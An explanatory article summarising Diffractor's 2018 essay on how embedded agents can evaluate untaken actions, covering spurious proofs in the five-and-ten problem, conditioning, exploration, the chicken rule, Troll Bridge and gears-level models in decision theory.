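# "Conditioning, Counterfactuals, Exploration, and Gears": how an embedded agent can judge actions it does not take

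## The post and the problem it addresses

*Conditioning, Counterfactuals, Exploration, and Gears* is a short essay in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose among actions. An author writing as Diffractor published it on 10 July 2018 on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites where researchers post informal work. Diffractor asks how an agent that is itself part of the world can work out what would follow from an action it almost never takes. Diffractor answers that the most general method is very likely the following: the agent takes such actions on rare occasions and judges them only by what happens then. The agent can do better when a compact set of rules, such as the laws of physics, describes how its surroundings respond to changes.

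### Authorship and occasion

The post came out of a writing exercise at the AI Summer Fellows Program, a summer school linked to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley. Participants had one day to write up ideas they had already been thinking about, and MIRI's *August 2018 Newsletter* (2018) calls the exercise a "one-day blogathon". *AI Alignment Writing Day 2018*, the index of the results, lists 28 posts, including this one. These circumstances probably explain why the post has no proofs and mentions several technical results only in passing.

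Diffractor is very probably Alex Appel, though the evidence is indirect. Diffractor's *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, which presents a theory of learning for agents that cannot fully describe their environment, names "Vanessa" as the other contributor. Filan (2021), an interview with Vanessa Kosoy about that series, names Appel as her co-author, and a comment by the MIRI researcher Abram Demski in MIRI's *September 2020 Newsletter* (2020) credits the work to the same two people. CHAI (2018), the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, also lists Appel among MIRI's participants at an August 2018 workshop for research interns, which places Appel at MIRI in the year of the post. The 2018 post includes an excerpt from an older post by Demski on what understanding adds to the ability to predict.

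### Agents inside their environment

Decision theory usually treats choice as maximizing a function *f*, where *f(a)* is the value of what results from action *a*. This assumes that someone can feed different actions into the world and compare the results.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, use two characters to explain the problem. Alexei is playing a video game. The game is a function from button presses to pixels, so he can consider what each input would produce. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to change, and she has no function to feed her actions into.

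An agent in Emmy's position is an *embedded agent*, meaning that it is part of the environment it reasons about and acts in. According to Demski and Garrabrant, such agents have no well-defined input and output channels, are smaller than their environment, can reason about and improve themselves, and are made of the same sort of parts as everything around them.

An agent's ability to reason about itself causes a problem when it weighs its options. Emmy's choice is a fact about her world, and she will make only one choice. If she can predict it, then asking what would happen if she did something else means supposing something she knows is false. A program could plausibly make such a prediction. A deterministic program's output can be calculated from its source code, and the standard Bayesian reasoner gives probability 1 to every logical truth, so if such a reasoner knew its own code, it would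 already know its own action. Agents with limited computing time fall short of this ideal, but they can still have the same problem.

Demski and Garrabrant study the case to show a gap in the theory, not because they expect future machines to be misled by their own predictions. The gap appears even when the agent knows everything about the world and only has to pick the larger sum of money.

### The five-and-ten problem

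An agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about how much money it gets. Demski and Garrabrant model this as two short programs, each of which can refer to the other's source code. The universe program returns 10 if the agent outputs 10, and 5 if it outputs 5. The agent program spends a long but limited time searching for proofs of sentences of the form "if the agent outputs 5, the universe returns *x*, and if the agent outputs 10, the universe returns *y*", where *x* and *y* can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof where *x* is greater than *y*, the agent outputs 5. Otherwise it outputs 10.

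Given enough time to search, the agent always outputs 5, although one would expect it to output 10. It does so because of the sentence S, "if the agent outputs 5, the universe returns 5, and if the agent outputs 10, the universe returns 0". In formal logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false, whatever B is, so the second half of S can be true even though it looks plainly wrong. The argument is as follows.

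1. Suppose that S has a proof within reach of the agent's search.
2. The agent finds the proof, sees that 5 is more than 0, and outputs 5.
3. S is now true. Its first half holds because the universe does return 5. Its second half holds because the agent does not output 10.
4. So if S is provable, S is true, and the agent's own proof system is strong enough to prove this.
5. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955, covers exactly this situation: a system that can prove "if S is provable, then S" can also prove S. The proof supposed in step 1 therefore exists, and the agent takes the $5.

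Demski and Garrabrant call such a derivation a "spurious proof". The agent chooses the $5 because the proof shows that the $10 is worth nothing, but the proof succeeds only because the agent chooses the $5. Further thought does not help, since every step of the reasoning is valid.

The set-up slightly favours 5, as they concede, because finding a proof triggers the output 5, while 10 is only the default. A fairer agent would accept any proof about what the two actions lead to, look for short proofs first, and take the better action according to the proof. In the simple universe above, that agent takes the $10, because the straightforward proof is very short. But if the universe is replaced with a program that behaves identically and is harder to analyse, the straightforward proof gets longer while the spurious one hardly does, so the agent finds the spurious proof first. Slight uncertainty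 about the environment often doesn't fix this either. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can make the same mistake when it reasons about that case.

People do not seem to get stuck like this, although they too can say odd things about actions they know they will not take. Someone certain of taking the $10 might say that they would have to be blind to take the $5. This is absurd but harmless because it concerns the worse bill, while the formal agent's absurd belief concerns the better one.

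An agent can fall into this trap without using proofs. Suppose an agent plays the game repeatedly, learns from experience, and starts with the false belief that taking the $10 bill would earn it nothing. It takes the $5 bill and receives $5, as it predicted. A thousand more rounds confirm its belief about the $5 bill but give it no evidence about the $10 bill. *Musings on Exploration*, a forum post about the same families of agents, makes the general point that once an agent is certain it will not take an action, arbitrarily bad guesses about the result can persist, because the agent never takes the action that would refute them.

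### Counterfactuals as conditional probabilities

A *counterfactual* is a claim about what would happen if something were so, here if the agent took an action that it does not take. Diffractor approaches counterfactuals through probability. The agent's beliefs come from a *logical inductor*, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. It works like a betting market in which simulated traders buy and sell statements, and the price of a statement serves as its probability. The algorithm sets prices so that no trader running in polynomial time can exploit them. What a program outputs is a mathematical fact, so a logical inductor can give the statement "the agent outputs 10" a probability of, say, 0.3 before anyone has finished the calculation. As the inductor's predictions of the agent improve, the probabilities of the actions the agent avoids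 fall towards zero.

With such probabilities in hand there is an obvious way to evaluate an action. Let *x* be the statement that the agent takes it and *y* the statement that some result follows. *Conditioning* on *x* means computing

P(y|x) = P(x and y) / P(x).

The agent sets aside every case in which *x* is false and finds the share of the remaining cases in which *y* is true. Diffractor defends this treatment of counterfactuals by arguing that a Bayesian agent already uses the same operation to learn. The agent conditions on *x* when it observes *x*, so it should also condition on *x* when it imagines observing it, and the two distributions are identical. The agent then expects from an action exactly what it would believe on learning that it had taken that action, and it needs no separate theory of hypotheticals.

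The weakness is that dividing by a small P(x) magnifies any error in P(x and y). Suppose that P(x) is 0.001 and P(x and y) is 0.0005, so the correct answer is 0.5. If the agent's estimate of P(x and y) may be off by 0.0003 in either direction, its answer could be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8. The table repeats the calculation for more common actions, with the same correct answer and the same error.

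| P(x) | P(x and y) | Range of P(y\|x) with an error of 0.0003 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.4994 to 0.5006 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.47 to 0.53 |
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| 0 | 0 | undefined |

Dividing by P(x) multiplies any error in the numerator by 1/P(x), which is 2 in the first row and 1,000 in the third. *Musings on Exploration* cites a theorem that optimal estimators that run in polynomial time also have larger errors in their conditional estimates when the condition is rarer.

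Diffractor also explains this more simply, in terms of sample size. Over 10,000 rounds, an action with probability 0.001 is taken about ten times. If the action leads to a given result half the time, the observed frequency of that result will typically differ from the true frequency by about 0.16. For an action with probability 0.5, which is taken about 5,000 times, the typical error is about 0.007.

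Errors of this size can decide which bill the agent takes. Let *x* be taking the $10 bill, again with probability 0.001, and let *y* be ending up with $10 rather than nothing. Taking the bill always yields $10, so P(x and y) is also 0.001 and the action is worth $10. An agent that estimates P(x and y) at 0.0004 instead computes a conditional probability of 0.4 and values the action at $4. It therefore takes the $5, and because it still rarely takes the $10, its estimate stays poor. If the agent took the $10 half the time, its estimate of P(x and y) would have to be wrong by more than 0.25 to reverse the decision.

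When P(x) = 0, the formula gives 0/0. Any value of P(y|x) is then consistent with the agent's other beliefs, because any number times zero is zero. This is the probabilistic version of the problem in the spurious proof, where every statement beginning "if the agent takes the $10" was true because the agent did not take it. Diffractor's remedy is an exploration step, which makes the agent take actions it would otherwise not choose with some small probability, so that P(x) is never zero.

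### Conditionals and counterfactuals

A well-defined ratio can still be the answer to the wrong question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) describes counterfactuals as conditionals about hypothetical possibilities, and philosophers have long distinguished them from ordinary "if" sentences with a pair of examples that goes back to Ernest Adams:

- If Oswald did not kill Kennedy, someone else did.
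- If Oswald had not killed Kennedy, someone else would have.

Nearly everyone accepts the first sentence. Kennedy was shot, so if Oswald didn't shoot him, someone else did. The second is a much stronger claim, and believing it requires thinking that a second assassin stood ready. Conditioning on present beliefs yields the first sentence. One keeps the knowledge that Kennedy died and discards the cases in which Oswald killed him, and in nearly all the remaining cases someone else did. To assess the second sentence, one goes back to the moment before the shot, changes what Oswald does, and asks how events would have unfolded.

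An agent deciding what to do seems to need to know what each action would bring about. Conditioning on an action instead tells the agent what else is probably true, given that it turns out to have acted that way. That can include facts about why it acted, which the action did not cause. Diffractor acknowledges the difference but defends conditioning, arguing that nobody had a better notion.

Some philosophers tie the two kinds of sentence more closely together. Dorr (2024), in *Some theses about the chances of counterfactuals*, begins from the thesis that the probability of "if P, Q" equals the conditional probability of Q given P, wherever the latter is defined. A version for counterfactuals replaces probability with objective chance at a particular time. This version handles the second Oswald sentence well, because just before the shot, the chance that someone else would kill Kennedy, given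 that Oswald did not, was presumably low. On this view, one can evaluate counterfactuals by conditioning, provided one uses the chances as they stood beforehand and leaves out what one has learned since.

The proposal does not carry over easily to Emmy. If her program is deterministic and outputs 5, then "the program outputs 10" is mathematically false. Its chance is therefore zero at every time, and chances conditional on it are undefined. Demski and Garrabrant argue more broadly that agents of this kind have to reason about logical impossibilities, which rules out most existing accounts of counterfactuals. A logical inductor that has not yet settled what the program does can still assign the false statement a probability above zero. The conditional probability is then defined, though it may be unreliable.

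## How exploration supplies counterfactuals, and where they mislead

### What exploration adds

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, a forum post about the kind of agent Diffractor has in mind, shows how a false belief about an untaken action can persist in a logical inductor. A series of agents plays the five-and-ten game, one per round, and each consults the inductor's market before choosing. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money and spends it on conditional contracts, bets that return the stake if their condition turns out false. The trader bets that taking the $5 bill yields $5 and that taking the $10 bill yields less. No other trader has enough money to move these prices, so the agent takes the $5. The first bet is then correct and the second returns its stake, so the trader loses nothing and can repeat both bets in every later round.

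If each agent takes each bill with some small probability ε, whatever the prices, an agent will occasionally take the $10. The second bet is then settled, and the trader loses money. Eventually the trader can no longer hold the price down, and the agents take the $10 in all but about a fraction ε of the rounds. Because each agent learns from what simpler versions of itself did, the method can guide even an agent that faces its decision only once.

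With a fixed ε, the agents keep making deliberate mistakes at a constant rate. Diffractor requires only that exploration happens infinitely often, so its frequency can fall towards zero. If the agent explores with probability 1/n in round n, the expected number of explorations after a million rounds is about 14, or 0.0014% of the rounds, and it grows without limit. With probability 1/n², the expected total over all time is only about 1.6, so the agent soon stops learning. According to a comment on *a difficulty with density zero exploration*, a post about such schedules, infinitely many explorations are guaranteed only if the inductor always learns, within a computable delay, whether a given round was exploratory.

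### The chicken rule

Agents that decide by searching for proofs already had a similar device, which Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, credits to Vladimir Nesov. Before looking for proofs about payoffs, the agent looks for a proof that it will not take some action. If it finds one, it immediately takes that action. This is the *chicken rule*, or "playing chicken with the universe". If the agent's proof system proves only true statements, the agent will never find such a proof, because it would then take the action and make the proved statement false. The agent therefore cannot dismiss the $10 bill by first proving that it won't take the bill.

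Benson-Tilsen proves that, for a class of simple agents that know the order in which they search for proofs, playing chicken is the only search strategy that guarantees the best action. The paper still calls the rule unsatisfying, because the agent seems to sabotage its self-knowledge and might delete the rule from its source code if it could.

The chicken rule never fires in reality, but it can still give the agent information about untaken actions because of how proofs relate to models. Such agents typically reason in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. PA proves a statement exactly when it is true in every model of the axioms, meaning every structure that satisfies them. Some of these models are nonstandard, which means they contain extra elements larger than every ordinary number. Since PA cannot prove its own consistency, there are nonstandard models in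 which one of the extra elements encodes a "proof" that the agent will not take action *a*. No ordinary number encodes such a proof, but in these models the chicken rule fires and the agent takes *a*.

If the agent really avoids *a*, these are the only models in which it takes *a*. A theorem of the form "if the agent takes *a*, the result is *u*" therefore describes what happens when the chicken rule fires because of a spurious proof. Diffractor points out that an agent conditioning on an action it otherwise avoids likewise looks at the cases in which the exploration step occurred.

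Demski, in *Troll Bridge*, a post that credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, connects the two devices through a series of small changes:

1. If you prove that you will not take an action, take it.
2. If your probability of taking an action is zero, take it. This is the same rule for an agent that gives probability zero to exactly the statements it can refute.
3. If your probability of taking an action is below ε, take it. This extends the rule to actions too rare for reliable estimates.
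4. Take the action at random with probability ε. The randomness now comes from outside instead of from the agent's predictions about itself.

### What conditioning selects

Exploration gives the agent data about every action, but all its data about an action it avoids come from unusual occasions. In Diffractor's example, someone who walks off a cliff would be badly hurt, and probably also has some sort of brain lesion, because people with healthy brains rarely walk off cliffs. Conditioning on the action therefore leads the agent to expect a lesion as well as injuries, even though the fall did not cause the lesion.

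The extra inference does no damage here, since walking off the cliff is a bad idea either way, but it matters when the avoided action is a good one. In a forum comment, Diffractor discusses an agent that chooses between two paths and takes the right-hand one mostly when a cosmic ray has disrupted it. Suppose the right path is worth 10 and the left path 9, but an agent hit by a cosmic ray gets nothing on either. If the agent starts out going left, its few trips to the right end badly, so it values the right path at close to 0 and keeps going left.

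The same selection affects the prediction in Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expects the agent to take both. Conditioning normally favours taking only the opaque box, because if the agent does so, the predictor probably expected it. Diffractor considers a version in which the predictor knows the agent's usual choice but cannot foresee its exploration steps.

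| Agent's usual choice | Opaque box | Taking one box pays | Taking both pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Both boxes | $0 | $0 | $1,000 |

An agent that usually takes one box earns $1,000,000 a round. In the rare rounds when it explores by taking both boxes, it earns $1,001,000, so it concludes that taking both is better and switches. The predictor then leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent's income drops to $1,000 a round. When the agent now explores by taking one box, it earns nothing, so it keeps taking both.

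The agent's estimates are accurate for exploratory choices, which don't affect the prediction, but they mislead it about deliberate changes of habit, which do. Philosophers who recommend taking both boxes would accept the agent's final choice because they hold that the contents are already fixed. But conditioning was supposed to let the agent account for the connection between its choice and the prediction, and exploration hides that connection. If the predictor could foresee exploration, exploratory two-boxing would earn only $1,000 and the agent would keep taking one box.

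*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* derives the same failure when the prediction comes from the agent's own inductor, so the predictor has no more information than the agent. The post also applies the argument to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. If the opponent tries to imitate the agent, it doesn't foresee the agent's exploratory defections and still cooperates, so the agent does better by defecting. The agent therefore learns to defect, which the opponent learns to expect.

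### Attempts to repair exploration

An obvious remedy is to explore in a way that others can predict, but *Predictable Exploration*, a 2017 forum post, identifies two problems with this. If the agent's own inductor can also predict the exploration, the agent knows which action it will take, and its estimates for the other actions become unreliable again. In a game, an opponent who predicts that the agent will cooperate can exploit it.

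The post suggests addressing the second difficulty by exploring whole policies instead of single actions. One such policy is to cooperate slightly more often than one expects the opponent to, which gives the opponent a reason to cooperate. To address the first difficulty, the agent could choose its policy using an earlier state of its inductor. The exploration would be unpredictable to that state but predictable to other players who had computed for longer. But the earlier state has less information, and the post gives no rule for deciding when a state is too early.

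Within a day of Diffractor's essay, the forum member Nisan posted a test environment based on this difficulty. The agent receives an observation, which may reveal whether it is about to explore, and a prior that correctly describes its own behaviour. It must then forecast the payoff of every action. The environment usually carries out the action with the highest forecast payoff, but with probability ε it picks one at random. Nisan judges an agent by the payoff it receives and by the accuracy of its forecast for the action carried out.

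An agent can do fairly well here by ignoring the observation and conditioning on each action under the prior, which includes exploration. But it then loses any other information in the observation. If it updates on the observation, it usually learns that it is not exploring. Some actions then have probability zero, and conditioning on them fails again. Nisan later defined an agent that does as well as possible in this environment by searching for the way of forming counterfactuals that yields the highest expected payoff under the prior. Nisan expected this agent to fail if the environment also punished exploration.

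Commenters on Nisan's first post disagree about whether agents should need exploration at all. One calls it a hack, arguing that an agent that has not finished thinking is already unsure what it will do, and that this uncertainty should be enough. Another objects that nearly all algorithms for repeated choices among options with unknown payoffs explore inferior options. The first replies that such experiments are worthwhile because the agent can use the results in later rounds. In a single decision, exploration serves only to make the counterfactuals well-defined. That distinction seems right, but it does not provide a replacement for exploration. Uncertainty from unfinished reasoning disappears as the reasoning advances, and a conditional probability needs some of it to remain.

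### Troll Bridge

Diffractor also mentions Troll Bridge, a problem in which the environment reacts to the agent's reasons. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason". In the version in *Musings on Exploration*, the dumb reason is exploration. The agent gets 0.5 for staying put, 1 for crossing successfully, and 0 if the bridge explodes.

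Let *q* be the probability that the agent crosses deliberately and *e* the probability that it crosses by exploration. Only deliberate crossings succeed, so the expected value conditional on crossing is q/(q+e). The table uses e = 0.01.

| Probability of deliberate crossing, q | Value of crossing, q/(q+e) |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.989 |
| 0.02 | 0.667 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.091 |
| 0 | 0 |

Crossing looks better than staying only when *q* is greater than *e*. An agent that regularly crosses on purpose sees mostly successes and keeps crossing, while one that never does so sees only explosions and keeps refusing, even though the bridge would hold if it decided to cross. Exploring less often does not help the second agent, because the value at *q* = 0 is 0 for every positive *e*.

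*Musings on Exploration* replies that this test is unfair because the troll punishes experimentation, which is how agents discover causes, much as researchers do with randomized trials. A troll can be designed to defeat most methods of learning by trial. If an algorithm deliberately overestimates untried options, or adds a bonus for information, the troll can blow up the bridge whenever that overestimate or bonus is the reason for crossing. The post suggests that even a person might never learn to cross if the bridge exploded whenever they considered trying something unusual to see what happened.

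The post makes a possible exception for Thompson sampling, which has no separate exploration step. The agent draws one hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and acts as if it were true. After a commenter objects that this method still randomizes, the author concedes that a troll could target it too, by punishing any crossing that the agent did not rank highest.

The unfairness reply is convincing for this version, where an agent with favourable enough initial beliefs crosses from the start. Demski largely agrees, and argues that the real problem is with agents that reason logically, which can refuse to cross whatever their initial beliefs.

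### The proof-based version

In the original version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. A safe crossing is worth 10, an explosion −10, and staying 0. The agent searches for proofs of what each action yields and takes the action with the highest proven payoff. *Troll Bridge* uses Löb's theorem, the result behind the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem, to show that it will not cross:

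1. Suppose that PA proves "crossing yields −10", and that the agent nevertheless crosses.
2. The agent would cross only if PA also proved that crossing yields a better payoff, 10 or 0.
3. PA then proves two incompatible payoffs for an action that the agent takes, so PA is inconsistent.
4. In that case the troll blows up the bridge, so crossing does yield −10.
5. PA can carry out this argument itself. It therefore proves that if "crossing yields −10" is provable, then it is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "crossing yields −10".
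6. The agent finds this proof, compares −10 with 0, and stays.

Demski accepts the agent's decision not to cross but objects to its reasoning. The agent acts only on proof, and it cannot prove that PA is consistent, so it cannot show that the bridge is safe. That should leave it unsure what would happen if it crossed, but it is certain that the bridge would blow up, as if crossing could make PA inconsistent.

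One commenter finds the reasoning sane because the agent could cross only if it had proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. Demski answers with the analogy of a chess player who can sacrifice the queen and force checkmate in four moves. The player reasons that only bad players give up their queens, that a bad player would bungle the checkmate, and that the sacrifice would therefore fail. The player rejects a good move because of what making it would suggest about their skill, when they should have worked out its consequences before deciding that it was foolish.

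The refusal is clearly a mistake when the agent can weigh risks. In a probabilistic version, the agent uses a chicken rule (if its probability of crossing is zero, it crosses), and the troll punishes only crossings that this rule triggers. A similar proof makes the agent certain that crossing ends in an explosion, so it refuses even if the explosion costs only 0.000001 and a safe crossing is still worth 10. At those stakes, crossing is worthwhile unless the probability of an explosion exceeds 99.99999%.

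*Troll Bridge* extends the result to logical inductors that explore. Such an agent may cross successfully for a long time, collecting 10 each round, until it finds the proof and stops. This case bears most directly on Diffractor's proposal, but the post omits the proof of this extension. A comment on *Musings on Exploration* notes that Löb's theorem fails if one replaces "provable" with "has probability at least 0.95". An argument about certainties may therefore not carry over unchanged to an agent that only becomes more confident over time.

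If the result holds, dropping the chicken rule is no solution, because the ordinary spurious proofs would return, and they are far more common than trolls. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, in which Demski returned to the problem in April 2021, proposes that an agent's counterfactual expectations should equal its conditional expectations in real situations, because otherwise someone can offer the agent a set of bets, each of which it accepts, that together guarantee a loss. But it does not require the agent to calculate the counterfactuals from the conditionals, whereas Diffractor treats the two requirements as one.

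That separation would block the Troll Bridge proof. Suppose, as the proof does, that PA proves "crossing yields −10". The agent's conditional expectation for crossing then drops to −10, but its counterfactual expectation can remain at 10. The agent crosses because crossing looks good, the troll allows it, and crossing yields 10. The statement's provability no longer implies the statement, so Löb's theorem does not apply. Without a proof that crossing yields −10, the conditional expectation can also stay at 10, and the two expectations agree in the actual situation.

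A troll could instead punish any agent whose two expectations differ. Demski replies that this troll would punish every agent that doesn't decide by conditioning, and that agents that decide by conditioning don't cross. No agent could then get across, so refusing to cross would no longer be a mistake.

The proposal still needs a reason for the two expectations to agree in practice when no rule forces them to. Demski considered further constraints on counterfactuals, or a new kind of conditional bet whose price does not automatically follow proofs about the action's result, but had constructed neither. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a construction that completes the proposal. Diffractor's statement that no better notion of counterfactuals existed may therefore still be true, although there is now a more specific idea of what a better one would do.

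### Sequences of actions

Even when no one predicts or punishes exploration, conditioning also works very badly for sequences of actions, as Diffractor notes in passing. If an agent takes each step of a ten-step plan with an independent probability of 0.01, the probability of the whole plan is 10⁻²⁰. An agent that attempted one ten-step sequence every second would carry out this plan by chance about once in three trillion years.

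The agent could estimate each step separately, needing only about a hundred attempts per step to see one example. But to combine these estimates, it would have to know that a step works the same way after an unfamiliar series of earlier steps as it did when the agent tried it. Exploring single steps cannot establish this if the environment may respond differently to each sequence.

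## Compact models as a source of counterfactuals

### Unrelated levers and shared laws

The more regular an agent's environment is, the better it can infer the result of an untried action from the actions it has tried. Diffractor's defence of exploration begins with an environment that has no regularity, the *multi-armed bandit*, in which the agent must find the best of several levers with unknown and unrelated payoffs.

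Suppose each of four levers pays either 0 or 1. There are then 16 possible environments, and an agent with no reason to favour any of them gives each the same probability. After it has pulled three levers, two environments remain. The fourth lever pays 1 in only one of them, so the probability that it pays 1 is still one half, and only pulling it can change that. Nearly all bandit algorithms explore in this way, which Diffractor takes as a strong clue that doing well in arbitrary environments requires trying bad options.

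Trying a lever can also mislead, as exploration does in Troll Bridge. Diffractor imagines a lever that gives a shock only when someone pulls it as an experiment. Someone who tried it without knowing how it works would reasonably conclude that it always gives a shock.

Physics is at the other extreme, because the same laws govern the actions people have tried and the ones they haven't. Someone who has only ever dropped stones off a table can calculate that a fall from a 20-metre cliff ends at about 20 metres per second, ignoring air resistance. The brain lesion in Diffractor's cliff example doesn't affect this calculation, because it doesn't rely on data about people who walk off cliffs. Diffractor points out that engineers regularly design things for conditions they have never experienced. Even for fairly likely events, people seem to imagine a world in which *x* is true and reason about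 what follows, rather than estimate P(x) and P(x and y) and compare them.

Compact laws may not fully explain this human ability. One commenter on the forum notes that parents warn children about hot stoves, adults draw on their civilisation's accumulated knowledge, and evolution has probably supplied some instincts about objects in space. Some of what looks like reasoning without exploration may therefore rest on exploration by other people or by ancestors.

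### Prediction and understanding

To explain what knowledge of such laws adds, Diffractor quotes Demski's February 2018 essay on "gears". In the passage, Demski sides with the physicist David Deutsch, who holds that understanding consists in having good explanations and is different from the ability to predict. Deutsch's example in *The Fabric of Reality* (1997) is general relativity, which predicts the motions of the planets slightly better than Newton's theory, but which he thinks matters because it revealed the curvature of space and time. In *Constructor Theory*, Deutsch describes the purpose of science as finding out what the world is like and why, not making predictions. Demski agrees with much of this but regrets that Deutsch gives no technical account of "explanation" or "understanding".

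Demski was looking for a definition of a *gears-level model*, a model made of connected parts whose rules say how a change in one part affects the others. Valentine (2017), in *Gears in understanding*, had introduced the idea as a matter of how tightly a model's variables constrain one another. LessWrong's *Gears-Level*, the site's reference page on the term, lists Valentine's three tests:

1. If the model turned out to be false, how much else could you infer from that?
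2. How incoherent is it to imagine that the model is accurate but one variable has a different value?
3. If you forgot the value of one variable, could you work it out again from the rest?

A row of interlocking gears passes the test easily. Neighbouring gears turn in opposite directions, so seeing one turn is enough to know the direction of the rest.

Demski contrasts gears-level models with the predictions of an imaginary Great Master, who is always right. A follower can predict perfectly by trusting the Master but cannot derive any of the predictions. Publishing a long list of the Master's rules hardly helps if the rules have no common theme. Demski compares this to a physicist who turns every equation in a textbook into tables of numbers and sends them to the Middle Ages. People then could use the tables but couldn't reconstruct a missing one. Demski concludes that having a gears-level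 model is like knowing a theorem's proof instead of having read the theorem in a book.

Diffractor's own answer, which follows the quotation, is that understanding allows even someone whose predictions are already as good as they can be to find interventions that make the environment behave in unprecedented ways. A perfect forecaster could correctly tell Emmy, the agent in the five-and-ten problem, that she will take the $5 bill and receive $5, but she still would not know what she would get by taking the $10 bill.

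*Gears vs Behavior* (Wentworth, 2019) gives an example that fits this account, an imaginary gearbox with a switch that disconnects the gears and that nobody has ever thrown. Records of the box's past behaviour contain nothing about the switch, but someone who can see inside can work out what it does. Wentworth connects this with Robert Lucas's 1976 criticism of using simple statistical models to evaluate economic policy. He adds that models without gears can still predict very well if data are plentiful and nothing about the system changes.

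Diffractor's notion of understanding is narrower than Deutsch's. For Diffractor, understanding is the additional ability to predict what would follow from actions nobody has taken, whereas Deutsch values explanations even when they barely improve predictions. The narrower notion is enough for an agent that only has to choose an action, and it is easier to state precisely.

### When a counterfactual is legitimate

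An if-then table lists every possible starting condition and its result. Diffractor proposes calling a counterfactual "legitimate" when a program much smaller than this table can describe how the result depends on the starting conditions.

Suppose a machine has 20 switches and a dial. The switches have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible settings, so the table has that many rows. If the rows are unrelated, the agent has to try every setting, which takes about 12 days at one per second. But if each switch adds a fixed amount to the reading, then

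reading = b + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₂₀s₂₀,

where each *s* is 1 if that switch is on and 0 if it is off. There are only 21 unknown numbers, and 21 trials settle them: one with every switch off, which gives *b*, and one with each switch on alone. The other 1,048,555 rows follow by addition. The first few look like this:

| Switches on | Reading | How the agent knows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | Trial |
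| Only switch 1 | 8 | Trial, so w₁ = 3 |
| Only switch 2 | 7 | Trial, so w₂ = 2 |
| Switches 1 and 2 | 10 | Calculation: 5 + 3 + 2 |

This machine passes Valentine's third test, because anyone who loses a row can recalculate it from the others. If the rows were unrelated, only a new trial could recover the missing one.

The agent can use any 21 settings that give independent equations, so it can leave out a setting it considers dangerous. However, ordinary experience may not provide enough variety. If switches 1 and 2 have always moved together, the agent knows that the pair adds 5 but not how much each contributes. To find out, it has to move one without the other, which it may not normally do. The compact rule therefore greatly reduces the need for exploration but does not always remove it.

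Most tables have no compact description. If each row can only be 0 or 1, fewer than one table in a million has a description more than 20 bits shorter than the table itself, because there are too few short programs. An agent that starts by considering all tables equally likely is in the same position as the agent with four levers and cannot say anything confident about an action it has not tried. Diffractor calls this starting point the maximum-entropy prior.

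### Compact models that disagree

Several compact models can fit the same evidence. None of the 21 trials had more than one switch on, so they are also consistent with a model that subtracts 100 whenever switches 1 and 2 are both on. This model is only slightly longer, but it predicts a reading of −90 instead of 10. Checking every pair of switches takes another 190 trials, and every group of three another 1,140, but ruling out all possible exceptions would require trying all of the roughly one million settings.

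More observation doesn't always help an agent choose between models. Suppose two lamps are always on or off together. The first lamp's circuit might power the second, or the second's might power the first. Both models are short and fit every observation so far, but they make different predictions about what happens if someone cuts the supply to the first lamp. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, cite a general result of this kind, the causal hierarchy theorem. Even complete knowledge of the probabilities of passive observations is almost never enough to answer every question about interventions. One deliberate experiment would distinguish the two lamp models, which is a point in favour of exploration.

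Rohin Shah, who summarised Diffractor's post in a newsletter on AI alignment, thinks the idea is important but notes that it has come up in other fields. In machine learning it is part of the problem of generalisation, where "no free lunch" theorems show that no method does well in every possible environment. In philosophy it is the problem of induction, or what justifies inferring unobserved cases from observed ones. These comparisons seem right for the switches, where the agent has to guess that a pattern continues. But an agent that knew every law of its environment would have solved the problem of induction and could still be unsure which counterfactual to consider.

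### What to hold fixed

A simple electrical circuit illustrates this. The example comes from the forum member steve2152, and Wentworth analyses it in *Is Causality in the Map or the Territory?* A 1 kΩ resistor is attached either to a supply that maintains 1 volt or to a source that maintains 1 milliamp. Both circuits obey Ohm's law (voltage equals current times resistance) and give identical readings. The readings differ only once someone replaces the resistor with one of a different resistance.

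| Resistor | With the voltage supply | With the current source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kΩ | 1 V, 1 mA | 1 V, 1 mA |
| 2 kΩ | 1 V, 0.5 mA | 2 V, 1 mA |

Ohm's law is very compact, but it doesn't determine whether the current or the voltage would change with a 2 kΩ resistor. Wentworth's solution is to include the power supply in the model. The question then has a physical answer, which anyone can check by swapping the resistor.

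The modeller still has to choose which questions the model should answer. Wentworth argues that this choice is less arbitrary than it looks, because some families of questions can be answered with very little information. A short summary of each component is enough to work out every voltage and current in a circuit. Answering a mix of questions about voltages, component weights and whether the number of protons in a wire is divisible by three would require separate information for each. The argument resembles Diffractor's criterion, applied to sets of questions instead of environments.

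A commenter objects that unless someone actually swaps the resistor, saying that one *could* swap it relies on another counterfactual. Wentworth agrees that counterfactuals ultimately belong to the model and not to the world, but replies that a model has to match the world to be useful, which severely limits the choice of model.

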